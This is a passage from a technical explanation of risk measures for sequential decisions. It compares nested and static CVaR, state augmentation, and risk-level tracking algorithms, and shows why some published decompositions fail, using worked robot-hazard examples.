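Nested CVaR gives the same two hazards a risk of 160. After the first step, the second hazard adds 80 whatever has happened, and at the start the first hazard adds another 80. Static CVaR is 103.2. If the robot met both hazards in a single step, nested CVaR would also be 103.2, even though the total cost would have the same distribution. If the second hazard always followed the first and never occurred without it, nested CVaR would again be 160. It can't distinguish accidents that cluster from accidents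 that don't, because the adversary can multiply probabilities by 20 again at every step.

Su and colleagues point out that this compounding can make nested CVaR infinite even when every run eventually ends. One example is the robot that stays stuck at each step with probability 90%, at a cost of 1 per step. It stays stuck in all of the worst 5% of outcomes at each step, so nested CVaR is calculated as if it were stuck forever and is infinite, while static CVaR is 37.4.

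Nested CVaR can also be too low. In the two-state tree it is 100, because both next states have a CVaR of 100, while static CVaR is 125. A more practical case is a robot that does two jobs in sequence, each with a 4% chance of an accident that costs 100 and ends the episode. After a safe first job, the remaining CVaR is 80. The worst 5% of outcomes at the first step are the 4% with an accident and 1% without one, so nested CVaR is (0.04 × 100 + 0.01 × 80)/0.05 = 96. This robot satisfies a nested CVaR cap of 96, although it has an accident in 7.84% of episodes and both its value-at-risk and its static CVaR are 100. Unlike a static CVaR cap, a nested one does not guarantee the chance constraint at the same level.

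Majumdar and Pavone still recommend nested measures for sequential decisions, though they admit that the composed number is harder to interpret than the risk of a total and leave open whether that can be avoided. Mortensen and Talebi see the choice as one about behaviour. An agent with a static measure may enter very risky states if the risk of the whole trajectory stays under control, which is unacceptable in some applications. A nested measure discourages such states at every step, which may be what the designer wants or may be too cautious.

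A nested measure is also less convenient as a cap than as an objective. *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (2015) noted that researchers had paid little attention to using nested measures as caps. By monotonicity, an undiscounted nested risk is at most d exactly when the agent can give every next state an allowance r(x′), an upper limit on the risk from there on, such that c_0 + ρ(r(x′)) ≤ d. An agent that maximises reward under the cap therefore has to know one number besides its state, its current allowance, much as it needs an extra number with a static cap.

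*Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) avoids the extra number by separately capping, at every stage, a conditional CVaR of the system's distance from a given set of states. This works for keeping the system near that set, but it limits a cumulative cost only if the designer first splits the budget between the stages.

### Keeping the running total

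The other solution is to keep the static measure, so that CVaR still describes the worst 5% of episodes, and give the agent a memory. Su and colleagues summarise what an agent must know to optimise each measure.

| Measure | Discounted total | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, nested CVaR | State | State |
| Entropic risk, EVaR | State and time | State |
| Value-at-risk, CVaR | History | History |

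(The same overview marks value-at-risk as coherent, which is a slip.)

For CVaR, the agent doesn't need the whole history. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 how to use the minimisation formula for this. For a fixed threshold t, minimising CVaR means minimising the expected excess E[(C − t)+]. Let W(x, y) be the smallest expected excess of the remaining cost over an amount y, starting in state x. Since the remaining cost is the present cost plus γ times the rest,

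W(x, y) = min over actions a of γE[W(x′, (y − c(x, a))/γ)],

and at the end of the episode W is −y if y is negative and 0 otherwise. This is an ordinary expected-cost problem with y added to the state. An outer search over t then minimises t + W(x_0, t)/(1−α), where x_0 is the initial state.

The agent commits to a plan at the start that it would not choose if it began afresh later. Once its cost has passed t, y is negative, and if later costs can't be negative, the expected excess is the mean of the remaining cost plus a constant, so the agent is indifferent to risk. It would prefer a 4% chance of costing 100, with a mean of 4, to a sure cost of 5. At the start of an episode, an agent minimising CVaR at 0.95 would make the opposite choice, because the gamble has a CVaR of 80 and the sure cost has a CVaR of 5. The later indifference is sensible from the point of view of the start, because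 an episode that has passed t is already in the tail, and CVaR is the average over the tail. But it may worry an operator who sees the robot become less careful just after an accident.

Researchers usually criticize the method as computationally inefficient. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this is because y is continuous even when the original problem has finitely many states.

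### Tracking the risk level instead

The algorithm by Chow and colleagues that tracks how much of the adversary's limit is left uses a different extra variable, the level at which the agent evaluates CVaR from the current state on. This level always lies between 0 and 1, so a grid can cover its whole range. If the adversary multiplies the probability of moving to x′ by a factor ξ, the tail share from x′ on becomes (1−α)ξ. CVaR at the current state is the largest average the adversary can produce of the next states' CVaRs at these new levels.

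For the two hazards at level 0.95, the adversary can raise the first hazard's probability from 4% to 80%, a factor of 20. The tail share after that hazard is then 1, so CVaR is the ordinary mean and the expected total is 100 + 4 = 104. The probability that the first hazard does not occur falls from 96% to 20%, and the tail share in that case shrinks from 5% to about 1%. The second hazard occurs throughout that worst 1%, so the CVaR is 100. The weighted average is 0.8 × 104 + 0.2 × 100 = 103.2, the correct static figure. Nested CVaR would have kept the level at 0.95 in both states.

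Hau and colleagues prove that this works for evaluating a fixed policy. Chow and colleagues used it to find the best policy, by letting the agent choose an action for each state and level. Many later papers built on that. Hau and colleagues show that using it this way is invalid, however fine the grid of levels. Their counterexample has two equally likely states and uses CVaR at level 0.5. The table turns their rewards into costs by subtracting each from 100.

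| State | Action | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | Gamble | 150 with probability 40%, otherwise 0 |
| First | Play safe | 100 |
| Second | Only one available | 90 |

If the agent plays safe, the worst half of episodes cost 100. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of episodes that cost 150 and another 30% that cost 90, so CVaR is 114. The lowest achievable CVaR is 100, but the algorithm returns 96.

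The algorithm errs by letting the adversary choose first and then picking the best action against that choice. Minimizing CVaR means choosing the policy whose cost is lowest after the adversary has made its most harmful response. If w is the probability that the adversary gives the first state, playing safe has a mean cost of 90 + 10w, and gambling has a mean cost of 150 − 90w when w is at least 0.4. An agent that knows w can play safe below 0.6 and gamble above it, so the adversary does best at w = 0.6, where both actions cost 96. No real policy can adapt to w in this way, because w is not something that happens in the world. Since the two actions tie at w = 0.6, the algorithm may well return the gamble.

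Godbout and Durand trace the fault to policies that depend on the current level. They prove that the algorithm's estimate for such a policy can err in only one direction. For a cost, the policy can look safer than it is but never more dangerous. They also give a problem in which no policy of this kind is optimal at every starting level. This undermines one advantage of the method, that a single training run should give policies for all levels, and they advise training for the level the designer wants.

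The version for EVaR, which Ni and Lai proposed in 2022, fails even for a fixed policy. At level 0.95, the adversary for EVaR can use about 3.0 of relative entropy on average. In the example with two hazards, it uses 1.5 on each, whatever happens at the first step. Ni and Lai's formula instead sets the amount left in each state by the factor by which the adversary changed that state's probability. With the same first move, that leaves 0.2 if the first hazard occurs and 4.0 if it doesn't. This restricts the adversary too much, so the formula understates the risk. Hau and colleagues give a corrected formula, which is exact for evaluating a policy but again fails for optimising one. This matters little for EVaR, since a designer can optimise it by solving a series of entropic risk problems.

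### The exact version for value-at-risk

For value-at-risk, the same idea works for both evaluation and optimisation. The probability that the total exceeds z is the average, over the next states, of the probability that it does so from there. It is therefore at most 1−α exactly when the designer can give every next state x′ an allowance κ(x′), with an average of at most 1−α, such that the total exceeds z from x′ with probability at most κ(x′). This gives

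VaR_α(C) = min over allowances κ of max over x′ of VaR_{1−κ(x′)}(C | x′).

The allowances are chosen to benefit the agent, so finding the best policy and finding the best allowances are both minimisations, and the algorithm can do them in either order. With CVaR, one is a minimisation and the other a maximisation, and swapping them produced the 96. The formula resembles the risk allocation that engineers use for chance constraints, but it avoids the slack of Boole's inequality because the agent can reach only one of the next states.

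For the two hazards, keeping value-at-risk at 0 would require an allowance of 100% if the first hazard occurs, since the total has then already reached 100. This uses up 4 of the 5 percentage points. The remaining point gives an allowance of about 1% after a safe first step, but the second hazard has a probability of 4%, so value-at-risk is 100, as before.

Li and colleagues published a similar method in 2022. Hau and colleagues corrected it for cases where the quantile isn't unique, as happens when costs are discrete. One of its inequalities must be strict or weak, depending on which end of the range of quantiles the designer means.

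This gives value-at-risk a limited computational advantage, since an algorithm can optimise it exactly with an extra variable that stays between 0 and 1. Hau and colleagues stress that their results don't affect the methods that track the running total, so an exact method exists for CVaR too, with a less convenient variable. Their theorem also concerns an agent that minimises value-at-risk. An agent that maximises reward under a cap has a different problem, because it must also account for the reward it gives up in each state.

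The allowances also reproduce the behaviour of the robot on the icy road, because the optimal plan gives a 100% allowance to states where staying below z is impossible or would sacrifice too much performance.
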